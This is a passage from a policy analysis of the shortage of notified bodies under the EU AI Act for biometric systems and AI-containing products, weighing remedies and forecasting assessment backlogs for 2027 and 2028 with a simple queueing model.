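Nobody has tested Article 46 yet, because the duties it suspends do not apply yet. It looks useful for a few urgent systems, but far too slow and narrow to clear a backlog of dozens.

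### Letting more providers assess themselves

A provider that is allowed to use internal control no longer has to wait for an assessor. For biometric systems, the quickest legal way to allow this is for the Commission to adopt common specifications, which it may do when the standards organisations miss their deadlines. The specifications would have to cover every requirement for high-risk systems, so the Commission's experts would face the same unsolved questions about accuracy and bias that have delayed the standards. If the specifications avoided those questions, providers would assess themselves against very little. Allowing internal control with neither standards nor specifications would require amending the Act again.

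Industry has long favoured internal control for products in general. *A New Legislative Framework for the Next Decade* (2025), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, says internal control is one of the main reasons the 2008 framework succeeded, because it keeps the burden on companies low. The testing companies disagree. *Produktregulierung* (2024), by their association TÜV-Verband, argues that too many products on the EU market break the rules, and that the law should require independent checks wherever the risks are substantial.

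Both associations are defending their members' income. Settling the argument would require comparing similar products with and without an outside assessment, and no such comparison exists for AI systems. The number of unlawful products is not enough, because some may come from sellers who ignore the safety rules and would also ignore a duty to hire a notified body.

The German machinery association VDMA suggests a compromise in which companies with repeated safety violations lose the right to assess themselves and must use a notified body. This would direct scarce assessors to the companies most likely to need them. It cannot help in December 2027, because no provider will have a record under the AI Act by then, but it could make wider use of internal control safer some years later.

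Lawmakers could also let biometric providers sell their systems after a self-assessment, provided that a notified body completes its own assessment within, say, twelve months. New systems would reach customers on time, and assessors could spread out their work. But if the notified bodies failed to finish within the year, the authorities would have to remove systems that customers already depend on or extend the permission.

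### How Britain returned to the CE marking

The United Kingdom faced a similar problem after it left the EU. In January 2021 it introduced its own product mark for Great Britain, the UKCA (UK Conformity Assessed) mark. It also turned its notified bodies into "approved bodies" that could issue certificates for the new mark. The government planned to stop accepting the CE marking a year later.

Although British and European requirements were still almost identical, a manufacturer with a certificate from a German notified body would have needed a second one from a British approved body for the same product. In some sectors, very few bodies could issue one. Until August 2023, Britain had only four approved bodies for medical devices, while the EU had about 40 notified bodies. The regulator then added three more British bodies. The construction industry warned that British laboratories could not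 retest all the radiators, glass and sealants on the market.

The government moved the deadline to January 2023 and then to the end of 2024. In August 2023 it announced that it would accept the CE marking indefinitely for 18 product laws, including those on toys, lifts and machinery. Legislation that took effect in October 2024 extended this to 21 laws. Medical devices and construction products have separate rules, but the government kept extending its acceptance of the CE marking for them too.

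A shortage of assessors was only part of the reason Britain accepted the CE marking. Many manufacturers sell far more in the EU than in Britain, so a second certificate would have added cost for little benefit, and some might have stopped supplying British customers. Accepting the CE marking avoided this without much loss of scrutiny, because a European notified body had already assessed the riskier products against nearly the same requirements. However, some manufacturers had prepared for the original plan to require British certificates and had paid for ones they no longer needed, while approved bodies had made capacity available for clients who never came.

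The EU can hardly copy this solution for face recognition, because no foreign certificate shows that a system meets the AI Act's requirements. Britain could rely on assessors in 27 other countries, but the EU has no comparable group outside its borders. The British case is more useful as a warning about repeated postponements. Each one gave companies more reason to wait for the next, and those that waited turned out to be right.

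### Borrowing assessors

Only one measure to increase the supply of AI assessors is already in force. It temporarily allows existing bodies that assess products to also assess AI in the kinds of products they know. This is fast and costs the public almost nothing, but it adds no staff, so the bodies' other clients may wait longer.

Under Article 39, assessment bodies from outside the EU may also do the work of notified bodies if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet the requirements of Article 31 or equivalent ones. The 2026 amendment left the article unchanged. The EU has agreements on conformity assessment with countries such as Japan, the United States and Australia, but these cover listed product sectors, and extending one to AI would require new negotiations.

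Such agreements also depend on politics, so a manufacturer that relies on a foreign assessor risks that assessor losing access to the EU market. This happened to Switzerland's notified body in May 2021, when new rules for medical devices began to apply and the EU and Switzerland had not updated their agreement to cover them.

A foreign testing company can usually enter the EU market faster by opening a subsidiary in a member state, as the British body BSI did in the Netherlands before Brexit. The subsidiary needs its own designation and staff, but it can subcontract work to colleagues abroad.

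Subcontracting is probably the quickest way for a notified body to bring in biometric skills. Laboratories already test the face and fingerprint sensors in phones and border gates, and some of their engineers could measure the stadium system's error rates without first learning to audit a company. The notified body pays the laboratory and passes the cost on to the provider.

Subcontracting adds less capacity than it appears to when notified bodies share a subcontractor. If three notified bodies send all their tests to one laboratory that can handle ten systems a year, together they can certify only ten systems a year. Outsiders would not notice, because the Act requires notified bodies to publish a list of their subsidiaries but not of their subcontractors. VDMA wants notified bodies to tell manufacturers about subcontracting in advance and to report it in NANDO, the Commission's public database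 of notified bodies. This rule would help manufacturers who worry about their trade secrets and would also show where several notified bodies depend on the same few people.

### Public laboratories and shared experts

A public laboratory could take over testing more easily than any other part of an assessment. It could keep a large set of photographs that no provider has seen, run each face recognition system on them and send the error rates to the notified body assessing that system.

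Suppose the small team, which has 200 working days a year and needs 40 for a first assessment, spends 12 of those 40 days reading documents, 8 auditing the company, 12 testing the system, and 8 writing the report and discussing it with the provider. If a public laboratory did the testing and the team needed only two days to study the results, an assessment would take 30 days. The team could then finish six or seven assessments in its first year instead of five.

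Taxpayers would have to pay for the photographs, but providers could cover the running costs through fees. The main objection is that providers would learn to do well on that one test. A laboratory can make this harder by replacing some of the photographs every year and limiting how often a provider may submit a system. A mistake in the photographs would also affect every certificate in Europe, whereas bodies that each wrote their own test would probably not all make the same mistake.

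The EU already pays for something similar in other fields. Since 2023, the EU and its member states have put about €220 million into four networks of test facilities for AI in health care, farming, manufacturing and cities. According to the preamble to the AI Act, these facilities should support notified bodies as well as providers. The Act also requires the Commission to designate testing centres that advise public authorities on AI. None of these facilities or centres has the specific task of testing face recognition for notified bodies, so somebody would have to assign it to them and provide the photographs and staff.

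Regulatory sandboxes, in which a provider develops a system under an authority's supervision, can save assessors some work too. A notified body must take favourable account of the authority's final report to speed up the assessment, within reason. The amendment gave member states until August 2027 to open their sandboxes, which is too late for most biometric systems, since they must comply by December of that year. Makers of products have another year and could benefit more.

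A provider that is waiting for a notified body may also test its system under real conditions before selling it. The amendment extended this option, which previously covered only Annex III systems, to Section A products. The people involved normally have to give informed consent, which a hospital could get from 200 patients but a stadium could hardly get from 40,000 visitors.

A shared pool of experts would help small notified bodies that cannot employ a full-time specialist in every field. Three bodies that each need a statistician for a third of the year could share one. The pool would not increase the total number of experts, and it would have to exclude those who also work for the providers under assessment. The Act already has a scientific panel of independent experts, and the amendment aligned the fees that member states may have to pay for its advice with what the Commission pays.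 But the panel supports the authorities that enforce the law, and notified bodies cannot use it.

Medical device law shows that a pool of experts can also lengthen the wait. For certain high-risk devices, a panel of European experts reviews the notified body's evaluation of the clinical evidence and has up to 60 days to give an opinion. This review may improve the decision, but it is done in addition to the notified body's own work. A pool saves time only if its experts do work that assessors would otherwise do.

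### A European agency

On 5 October 2026 the TÜV-Verband proposed an "EU Product Compliance Agency". It wanted to expand an idea that the Commission had floated in May 2025, a European authority to supervise products already on the market. According to Hesse (2026), in *TÜV-Verband will Produktsicherheit in der EU vereinheitlichen*, the agency would have four tasks:

- coordinating market surveillance and customs checks
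- making the supervision of notified bodies more uniform
- setting common standards for accreditation
- connecting digital systems through the digital product passport, an electronic record of a product's compliance

The agency would not assess products, so it would add no assessors directly, though it could help applicants that are stuck with a slow or inexperienced national authority. It could also make it harder for a notified body to gain an advantage by applying in a lenient country. The plan would benefit the association's members, who would keep the paid work of assessment and get more predictable supervision, but that does not make it wrong.

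Accreditation seems to matter most to assessors. TÜV-Verband's *Standortfaktor Akkreditierung* complained that accreditation practice differs between member states. The association's later paper, *Akkreditierungs-Readiness als Voraussetzung für einen funktionierenden EU-Binnenmarkt* (2026), argued that the single market cannot function unless accreditation is ready in time. EUROLAB (2026), an association of laboratories and other assessment bodies, also wants the reform of the 2008 framework to make accreditation more efficient. Slow, careful accreditation may be worth more than fast accreditation in a field where nobody has done the job before, although applicants naturally prefer a quick process.

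The manufacturers' associations Orgalim and VDMA also want a European authority, but theirs would carry out market surveillance, looking for unlawful products already on sale. If it worked well, it would reduce the need for assessors by making internal control less risky. A new agency needs its own law, a budget and a host city, so it is very unlikely to be working by August 2028.

A European body could also do the assessments itself, as the EU's aviation safety agency does for aircraft designs. It would have no clients to lose, and it could build one strong team instead of several weak ones. The amendment does not go nearly this far, and leaves even the assessments under the AI Office to notified bodies. In its proposal, the European Commission estimated that it would need 53 full-time staff for its new tasks of supervising AI systems and running a sandbox, 15 of whom it could move from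 other work. A public assessor would need more staff, and would recruit from the same places as the notified bodies.

### Time limits for assessors

The Commission could try to speed up notified bodies by giving them deadlines, as it proposed for medical devices in December 2025. TÜV-Verband and IG-NB's *Position on the Commission public consultation*, written jointly with a group representing Germany's notified bodies for medical devices, welcomed more uniform rules but warned against requirements that nobody could meet and against sacrificing patients' safety for speed.

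They are plainly self-interested, but their concern is justified. A body that cannot meet a deadline can hire more people, turn away new clients or do less testing. If specialists are scarce, hiring will be the hardest of the three. Turning clients away makes the body's figures look better but leaves those providers waiting elsewhere, and missing tests are hard to spot from outside. A deadline would therefore work best in a sector that has spare staff but works slowly. That may now be true of medical devices, but is very unlikely for face recognition in 2027.

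### AI tools that read the files

Notified bodies have started to use AI in their own work. RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments* covers a panel discussion of this at a conference in Barcelona. The most obvious task is checking whether a file is complete. A language model can also look for contradictions, such as a test report that describes version 3.1 of a model and a user manual that describes version 3.4. It can translate documents and draft parts of the assessor's report, and an AI agent can write and run much of the code for testing a system.

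There is little evidence on how much time this saves. Experts at the same conference said specialised tools can save device companies time and money, according to RAPS's *Experts*, but stressed that the tools have significant limits and need subject experts to stay in control. These were opinions about companies' paperwork, and no notified body appears to have published how many hours its tools saved or how many errors they made.

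The likely gain for the small team is moderate. Suppose a tool halves the time for reading documents and writing the report, which saves 10 of the 40 days, but checking its output adds four. Each assessment then takes 34 days, and the team finishes almost six a year instead of five. If the team also used the public laboratory, each assessment would take 24 days, and the team could finish eight a year. Neither would shorten the visit to the provider's offices.

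A false alarm from the tool wastes an hour of the assessor's time, but if the tool misses a real fault, the assessor may never look at that page. An assessor who has seen the tool get 50 files right will probably read the fifty-first less carefully. The tool improves assessments only if the assessor still finds some of the faults it misses.

A notified body could measure this before relying on the tool. It could add mistakes to old files, then have some assessors review them with the tool and others without it. The comparison would show how many hours the tool saves and how many faults each group misses. Experts quoted in RAPS's *AI in regulatory* recommended checking such tools for as long as they are in use, rather than validating them only once, with more effort where the risk is greater. That makes sense because suppliers update their models often, and an earlier result may not hold after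 an update.

The notified body is responsible for the certificate, whatever software it used. It must give the provider reasons for its decision, so an assessor who cannot explain why the tool flagged something has to investigate it before using it as a ground for refusal. The body must also protect the provider's trade secrets, so assessors cannot paste a provider's file into an ordinary online chatbot. The choice of tool can also create a conflict of interest. If the Leipzig company uses a language model from a firm that also sells emotion recognition software, it should probably not use that model to assess the firm's product.

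AI may shorten the wait more by helping providers than by helping notified bodies, since manufacturers and their incomplete files account for much of the wait for medical device certificates. A provider could use an AI tool to check that its file is complete before it applies. The notified body might offer the tool, as long as it only lists what is missing. Suggesting how to fill the gaps would come close to the consultancy that Article 31 forbids.

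The same tools make it easy to write a long and convincing file about a poor system. A provider can use a language model to produce an orderly 80-page risk management plan within minutes, whether or not anybody at the company follows it. As this becomes common, assessors will learn less about a company from a tidy file, and tests and conversations with its engineers will matter more. Notified bodies that save time on reading should therefore spend some of it on testing, even though this means completing fewer assessments.

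### Speed, cost and lost scrutiny

| Response | How soon it could help | Who bears the cost | Loss of scrutiny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another postponement | At once, after a new law | People affected by unchecked systems, and assessors who hired early | Large, and partly permanent |
| Authorisation under Article 46 | Weeks or months for each system | The authority that examines the system | Small if it examines properly |
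| Internal control under common specifications | Probably a year or more | The Commission, and people harmed by missed faults | Depends on how demanding the specifications are |
| Self-assessment now, notified body later | After a new law | Customers, if a system later fails | Moderate for a year, large if extensions follow |
| Existing product bodies | Already in force | Their other clients, who may wait longer | Small if they have AI specialists |
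| Foreign bodies under Article 39 | Years | The EU's negotiators, then providers | Small if the requirements are equivalent |
| Subcontracting | Months | Providers, through higher fees | Small if the notified body understands the tests |
| Public test laboratory | One to two years | Taxpayers, then providers | None, and probably a gain |
| Shared pool of experts | About a year | The bodies or authorities that share them | Small |
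| European agency | After 2028 | Taxpayers | None, and possibly a gain |
| Time limits for assessors | After new rules | Notified bodies | Potentially large and hard to see |
| AI tools | Already in use | Notified bodies | Unknown |

The times are rough estimates, but the measures that relieve a whole queue fastest tend to reduce scrutiny the most, while a public laboratory or a new agency takes years to prepare. A government that waits until providers complain about the queue will therefore have few options on the list other than another postponement.

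For biometric systems, subcontracting and a public set of test photographs seem to be the best options, because they reduce the workload of the specialists who are hardest to find. The photographs would remain useful after the standards are available and most providers switch to internal control, since market surveillance authorities could use them to check systems already on sale. For medical devices, the assessors exist but have two sets of deadlines to meet, so more complete files from manufacturers would probably help more than additional notified bodies.

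## How much assessment capacity to expect in 2027 and 2028

Forecasting the queue for notified bodies requires four numbers: the number of assessors, the hours a year each can spend on files, the hours each file takes, and the number of files that arrive. For AI systems, most of these are still guesses, but the calculation is simple enough for a reader to redo with better numbers.

### The model

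Yearly capacity = assessors × productive hours per assessor ÷ hours per file

Next year's backlog = this year's backlog + new applications − completed files, but never less than zero

Suppose a notified body for biometrics has four AI assessors who each work 1,600 productive hours a year (200 days of eight hours), and assessing a file takes 640 hours. Its capacity is 4 × 1,600 ÷ 640, or ten files a year. If ten files are waiting at the start of the year and 30 more arrive, 30 are left at the end. If only three were waiting and two arrived, the body would finish all five, and the unused half of its capacity would not carry over to the next year.

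Dividing the backlog by the next year's capacity gives a rough waiting time. If 30 files are waiting and capacity is ten files a year, a new applicant waits about three years before anyone starts on its file.

Hours per file are the hardest input to estimate. The 40-day assessment in the earlier examples comes to 320 hours, but medical device bodies seem to need far more. Team-NB's members had 3,358 full-time equivalent assessment employees and 741 contractors in 2025, and issued about 4,800 certificates under the two device regulations that year. At 1,600 hours per person a year, that is nearly 1,400 hours per certificate. The Commission-funded survey's figures for all notified bodies give about 1,100.

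These figures overstate the work on one new file, because the same people also carry out surveillance, handle changes and issue other kinds of certificates. But AI assessors will soon have to carry out surveillance too. The forecast therefore uses 640 hours for a biometric file, with a range of 320 to 1,280.

One year of medical device work offers a rough check on the capacity formula. Team-NB's members lost about 11 per cent of their assessment staff in 2025, counting employees and contractors together, and issued 11 per cent fewer device certificates than in 2024. Those figures closely match the formula, but the Austrian National Public Health Institute, which surveys all the bodies, found that output rose by more than 40 per cent in the year to October 2025. Either hours per certificate can change a lot from year to year, or the two surveys count certificates differently.

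### Why waits grow before capacity runs out

The backlog formula treats each year as a single block, so it misses delays within the year. Applications arrive in bunches and some files take much longer than others, which causes delays when a team has little free time.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can be used to estimate the wait. In its simplest standard model, applications arrive at random, the time each file takes varies widely, and a team works on one file at a time. If *u* is the share of capacity in use, the average wait before work starts is *u* ÷ (1 − *u*) times the average time per file. A team that can complete ten files a year takes an average of 1.2 months for each. At 90 per cent use, the average wait is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 × 1.2, or 10.8 months.

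| Share of capacity in use | Wait with one team | Wait with two teams sharing one queue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.2 months | 0.4 months |
| 80% | 4.8 months | 2.1 months |
| 90% | 10.8 months | 5.1 months |
| 95% | 22.8 months | 11.1 months |

Going from 80 to 90 per cent adds six months to the wait for one team, and going from 90 to 95 per cent adds another twelve. Above 100 per cent the queue keeps growing, so the wait has no stable average.

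These are long-run averages, and a queue that starts empty in December 2027 would take years to reach them. Real files also vary less in how long they take than the model assumes. If every file took the same time, the waits for one team would be half as long but would still climb steeply.

The last column shows why the codes in Annex XIV matter for waiting times. Two bodies that both cover face recognition almost share one queue, since a provider can go to whichever is free. If one covers only face recognition and the other only emotion recognition from voices, each has its own queue, and the same number of assessors leaves providers waiting about twice as long or more.

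### Counting backwards from the deadlines

A provider that wants a certificate by the day the new duties start to apply must apply early enough to agree a contract and complete the assessment. If it needs a newly designated body, that body must have applied for designation even earlier.

The observed durations come from medical devices, where most notified bodies take 13 to 18 months from contract to certificate, and designating a notified body takes 14 months to two years or more. Emergo by UL's *New data available European Commission’s data dashboard* puts the average time between application and contract at about two months.

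AI assessments might go faster. In Team-NB's survey, 14 per cent of answers gave an average time of under six months for a new device certificate. The table therefore includes a fast pace, which assumes one month for the contract, five for the assessment and eight for the designation.

| | Fast pace (assumed) | Device pace, short end (measured) | Device pace, long end (measured) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
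| Contract and assessment | 6 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| Designation | 8 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| Biometric provider applies by | 2 June 2027 | 2 September 2026, passed | 2 April 2026, passed |
| Biometric body applies by | 2 October 2026, passed | 2 July 2025, passed | 2 April 2024, passed |
| Product manufacturer applies by | 2 February 2028 | 2 May 2027 | 2 December 2026, passed |
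| New body for products applies by | 2 June 2027 | 2 March 2026, passed | 2 December 2024, passed |

Eight of the twelve dates had passed by early December 2026. At the measured pace, no biometric body could have applied in time, because the rules on notified bodies took effect only in August 2025. An organisation that applied in December 2026 could issue its first biometric certificate in February 2028 at the fast pace, and in May 2029 at the short end of the device pace. The first certificate for a face recognition system will therefore probably come after the duties begin.

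The last row does not affect product bodies that are already allowed to assess AI under their temporary power. Their clients only have to meet the manufacturer's own deadline, and most still had time to do so.

New time limits for medical device bodies could help these manufacturers. The Commission turned its draft limits into law on 4 May 2026 with Implementing Regulation 2026/977, which MedTech Europe welcomed in *MedTech Monthly May 2026* (2026). According to I3CGlobal's *EU MDR & IVDR Update*, notified bodies have at most 30 days for the application and contract, 120 for the quality system audit, 90 for the technical documentation and 20 for the decision.

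That adds up to 260 days if the steps run one after another. If the notified body used all 260 days and manufacturers still accounted for 58 per cent of the total time, the share IPN reported, the whole process would take about 620 days, or 20 months, which is again at the long end of the range for devices.

### How quickly certifiers appear under a new law

The number of AI bodies in 2028 depends on how quickly organisations apply and get through the procedure. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a discouraging precedent. It came into force in May 2016, has applied since 25 May 2018, and lets accredited bodies certify that a company handles personal data as the law requires.

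Luxembourg's data protection authority adopted the first national certification scheme, GDPR-CARPA, in May 2022, and accredited the first body to certify companies under it that October. That month the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, also approved Europrivacy, the first scheme valid across the EU. Companies have obtained few certificates since then, and there seems to be no published total for the EU.

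| Law | Start | First body | Later count | Same pace under the AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MDR | November 2017 | After 14 months | 18 after 37 months | First body in October 2026, 18 by September 2028 |
| IVDR | November 2017 | Within 37 months | 4 after 37 months, 12 after 73 | 4 by September 2028, 12 by September 2031 |
| GDPR | May 2018 | After 53 months | No reliable total | First body in January 2030 |

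Assessment capacity will probably grow faster under the AI Act than it did under the GDPR. GDPR certification is voluntary, so companies could wait, and certification bodies could not be accredited until an authority had approved a scheme. Once Luxembourg had a scheme, the first body was accredited within five months. Under the AI Act, authorities can designate notified bodies before the standards are ready, and a biometric provider cannot sell its system in the EU without a certificate.

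The MDR's pace is too optimistic a guide for biometrics, because most of its applicants had already been certifying devices for years. By early December 2026, the AI Act had probably fallen behind that pace. The IVDR is the closest match to biometrics because it had few experienced bodies and many clients who had never needed one, although its first bodies also came from the older device system. The IVDR had four bodies after about three years, which is the best single guide to how many biometric bodies will exist in late 2028.

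### The inputs

The forecast counts a biometric provider as waiting once it is ready to apply, even if no body exists to accept its application. Official surveys would miss such providers. The forecast also assumes that a newly designated body adds no capacity in its first six months, because an assessment takes at least that long even at the fast pace.

| Input | Value | Range | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
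| Productive hours per assessor | 1,600 a year | Not varied | Assumed |
| Bodies for medical devices | 52 | None | Measured |
| Medical device bodies with an AI team | 20 | Not varied | Assumed |
| AI assessors per biometric body | 4 | Not varied | Assumed |
| AI assessors per product body | 3 | Not varied | Assumed |
| Hours per biometric file | 640 | 320 to 1,280 | Assumed, with medical device figures as a guide |
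| Hours for the AI part of a product file | 160 | 80 to 320 | Assumed |
| Biometric files ready by the end of 2027 | 10 | 5 to 20 | Assumed |
| New biometric files in 2028 | 30 | 15 to 60 | Assumed |
| Share of biometric files that still go to a body once standards exist | 20% | Not varied | Assumed |
| Medical AI files in 2028 | 250 | 125 to 500 | Estimated |
| Other product files in 2028 | 50, or 20 with standards | 25 to 100 | Assumed |

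Three AI assessors per product body seems reasonable because the median Team-NB member has only 22 assessment employees. A product file needs fewer hours of AI assessment than a biometric file because the body has to audit the manufacturer and read most of its documentation anyway.

The estimate of 250 medical files is based on the more than 200 AI-enabled devices that the US regulator authorised in 2023, plus some devices that change significantly. The European radiology market grew by only about eighteen products a year, so 250 is more likely too high than too low.

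### Three scenarios for biometric systems

Only the standards and the number of designated bodies matter here. In the smooth scenario, the Official Journal cites the last of the standards in autumn 2027, and authorities designate two bodies by 1 October 2027 and three more by April 2028. In the middle scenario, the last citation comes at the end of 2028, and authorities designate one body by 1 January 2028 and two more by July. In the strained scenario, the last citation comes later still, and authorities designate only one body, in July 2028.

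| Biometric systems | Smooth | Middle | Strained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notified bodies at the end of 2028 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Files that need a body by then | 8 | 40 | 40 |
| Files completed in 2028 | 8 | 5 (2 to 10) | 0 |
| Files waiting at the end of 2028 | 0 | 35 (30 to 38) | 40 |
| Wait before work starts on a new file | None | 14 months (6 to 30) | 4 years (2 to 8) |

The ranges come from varying the hours per file. In the middle scenario, one body is active for half of 2028 and completes five files (0.5 × 4 × 1,600 ÷ 640). With ten files left from 2027 and 30 new ones, that leaves a backlog of 35 at the end of 2028. Three active bodies can then complete 30 files in 2029, so a new applicant waits about 14 months.

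A four-year queue would not last, because providers would give up or lawmakers would postpone the duty again. The strained column is therefore a better measure of political pressure than of actual waiting times.

In the smooth scenario, the bodies could complete 22 files in 2028 but would receive only eight, and in 2029 they could complete 50 but might receive six. With so little work, some would leave the field, and a provider whose system falls outside the standards might then struggle to find a body to assess it.

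The standards will probably not arrive in time for this scenario, although two more drafts have reached public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May 2026. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, on logging, transparency and human oversight, lists 28 May 2026 for the enquiry and 30 May 2027 for publication. If citation takes three months, as it did for the quality management standard, the Official Journal will cite prEN 18229-1 around the start of September 2027.

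That would leave providers three months to apply it, and they would still need the standards on accuracy, bias and data sets. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) described those as confidential working drafts in April 2026 and reported a target of completing the standards by the end of the year. The planned date for prEN 18229-1 is already five months after that target. The chance that all the standards are cited before 2 December 2027 is perhaps one in ten. An outcome close to the middle scenario seems most likely, with a probability of a little over half.

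### Three scenarios for Section A products

For products, it also matters whether medical devices leave Section A and whether existing bodies may legally assess AI before they have an AI designation.

In the smooth scenario, the standards are ready, medical devices are no longer covered, and ten assessment bodies for other products have AI teams and may use the temporary power. In the middle scenario, medical devices are still covered, and 20 medical device bodies may use the power. Bodies for toys, lifts and other products need a designation, which two get by January 2028 and two more by July. In the strained scenario, every body needs a designation, which five get by January 2028 and five more by July.

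| Section A products | Smooth | Middle | Strained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bodies able to assess AI at the end of 2028 | 10 | 24 | 10 |
| Files that need a body in 2028 | 20 | 300 | 300 |
| AI parts completed in 2028 | 20 | 280 (265 to 300) | 75 (37 to 150) |
| AI parts waiting at the end of 2028 | 0 | 20 (0 to 35) | 225 (150 to 263) |
| Added wait for a new file | None | 2 months (0 to 7) | 9 months (3 to 21) |

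The model counts assessors' work but excludes the months when the manufacturer has the file. For medical devices, the added wait therefore comes on top of the usual 13 to 18 months.

In the middle scenario, medical device bodies could handle 600 AI parts a year and would receive 250. All 20 files left waiting are for other products. Grouping those products together understates the shortage for some of them, because two bodies for toys cannot assess lifts.

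Whether medical devices leave Section A depends on the device reform. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) expected the reform to become the main forum for settling how the AI Act and the device rules fit together. The full Parliament was due to vote on it in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The member states had reached the progress report stage in June, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). Medical devices are about as likely as not to leave Section A before August 2028.

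The strained scenario has perhaps a one-in-five chance of happening. It would require most authorities to interpret the temporary power strictly, including for bodies that have assessed medical software for years.

### Which input matters most

Changing one input of the middle scenario at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Change to the middle scenario | Biometric files waiting | Product files waiting |
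| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35 | 20 |
| Half as many files, or twice as many | 15 or 75 | 0 or 70 |
| Half the hours per file, or twice as many | 30 or 38 | 0 or 35 |
| Standards cited before the duties begin | 3 | 0 |
| Medical devices leave Section A | 35 | 20 |
| All product bodies need an AI designation first | 35 | 225 |

For biometric systems, the result depends most on the number of files, which nobody has measured. The standards have the second-largest effect and are the only input that could nearly empty the queue. Hours per file hardly matter in 2028 because so few assessors will be allowed to work. They become important in 2029, when three bodies are active and the wait could be 6 to 30 months.

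For products, the temporary power matters far more than any other factor. The transfer of medical devices changes nothing in the middle scenario because the bodies that assess them have spare capacity. If every body needed a designation first, the transfer would remove 250 of the 300 files and end the shortage.

### Could there be no shortage at all?

Some people expect no shortage of assessment capacity because few systems need a notified body. This is a reasonable view, since under the Act providers in seven of the eight areas of Annex III never need one.

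The model's estimate of the total work supports them. The 40 biometric files would take 25,600 hours, a year's work for 16 people. The AI parts of 300 product files would take 48,000 hours, a year's work for 30 people. The total of 46 people is less than 1 per cent of the roughly 4,900 full-time assessment staff at medical device bodies, and Europe surely has that many people who can do this work.

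The argument fails for biometric systems because those people cannot start until an authority has designated their employer. In the middle scenario, assessors can complete five files in 2028, so there will be a shortage if more than five of the 40 providers need a certificate by then. In the strained scenario, even one application would create a shortage.

Five or fewer is possible. The 40 files are a guess, and Article 111(2) gives every provider a reason to sell its first unit before 2 December 2027. If most of them do, there will be no queue, but nobody outside those companies will have assessed the systems.

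For medical devices, the sceptics are probably right, at least about AI. A manufacturer may still wait a year and a half for a certificate, but mostly for reasons that also delay devices without AI, such as heart catheters.

A shortage of assessment capacity for biometric systems need not last long. Three bodies could complete 30 files a year, which would keep up with 30 new files a year but leave the backlog of 35. Two more bodies would clear that backlog in less than two years. The missing standards, once available, would reduce it faster, because most of the waiting providers could then assess their own systems.

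### What would change the forecast

| Date | What to look for | How to revise the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2026 | The Parliament's vote on the device reform | If the transfer survives, raise its chance to about 60%; if not, lower it to about 20% |
| 18 December 2026 | Drafts on accuracy, bias and data sets in public enquiry | If any is missing, drop the smooth biometric scenario unless the Commission prepares common specifications |
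| 12 January 2027 | Planned publication of the cybersecurity standard | If it slips by more than two months, expect the later standards to slip too |
| 30 June 2027 | A first body on the Commission's list for the AI Act | If there is none, make the strained biometric scenario the likeliest |
| 1 and 2 August 2027 | Commission guidelines and delegated acts on overlaps with product law | If they remove real work, cut the 160 hours per product file |
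| 1 October 2027 | Bodies with a biometric code | With two or more, use the smooth scenario's number of bodies; with none, the strained one's |
| 28 January 2028 | AI applications from medical device bodies | With fewer than nine, expect a shortage even if the temporary power works |
| End of 2028 | First completed biometric files | Replace the assumed 640 hours with the real figure |

In the model, the threshold is nine bodies because nine bodies with three AI assessors each can complete 270 files a year, slightly more than the 250 expected.

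The Future of Life Institute's table of national authorities gives an earlier indication of capacity than the Commission's list. If France and Spain still had no working notifying authority by spring 2027, the middle scenario's estimate of three biometric bodies would look too high.

The most useful number is how many companies plan to launch a new biometric system in Europe in 2028, but no official calendar includes it. The EU database will start to show it only once providers have to register. A notifying authority could learn it sooner by asking each assessment body that applies for notification how many providers have already enquired about an assessment.
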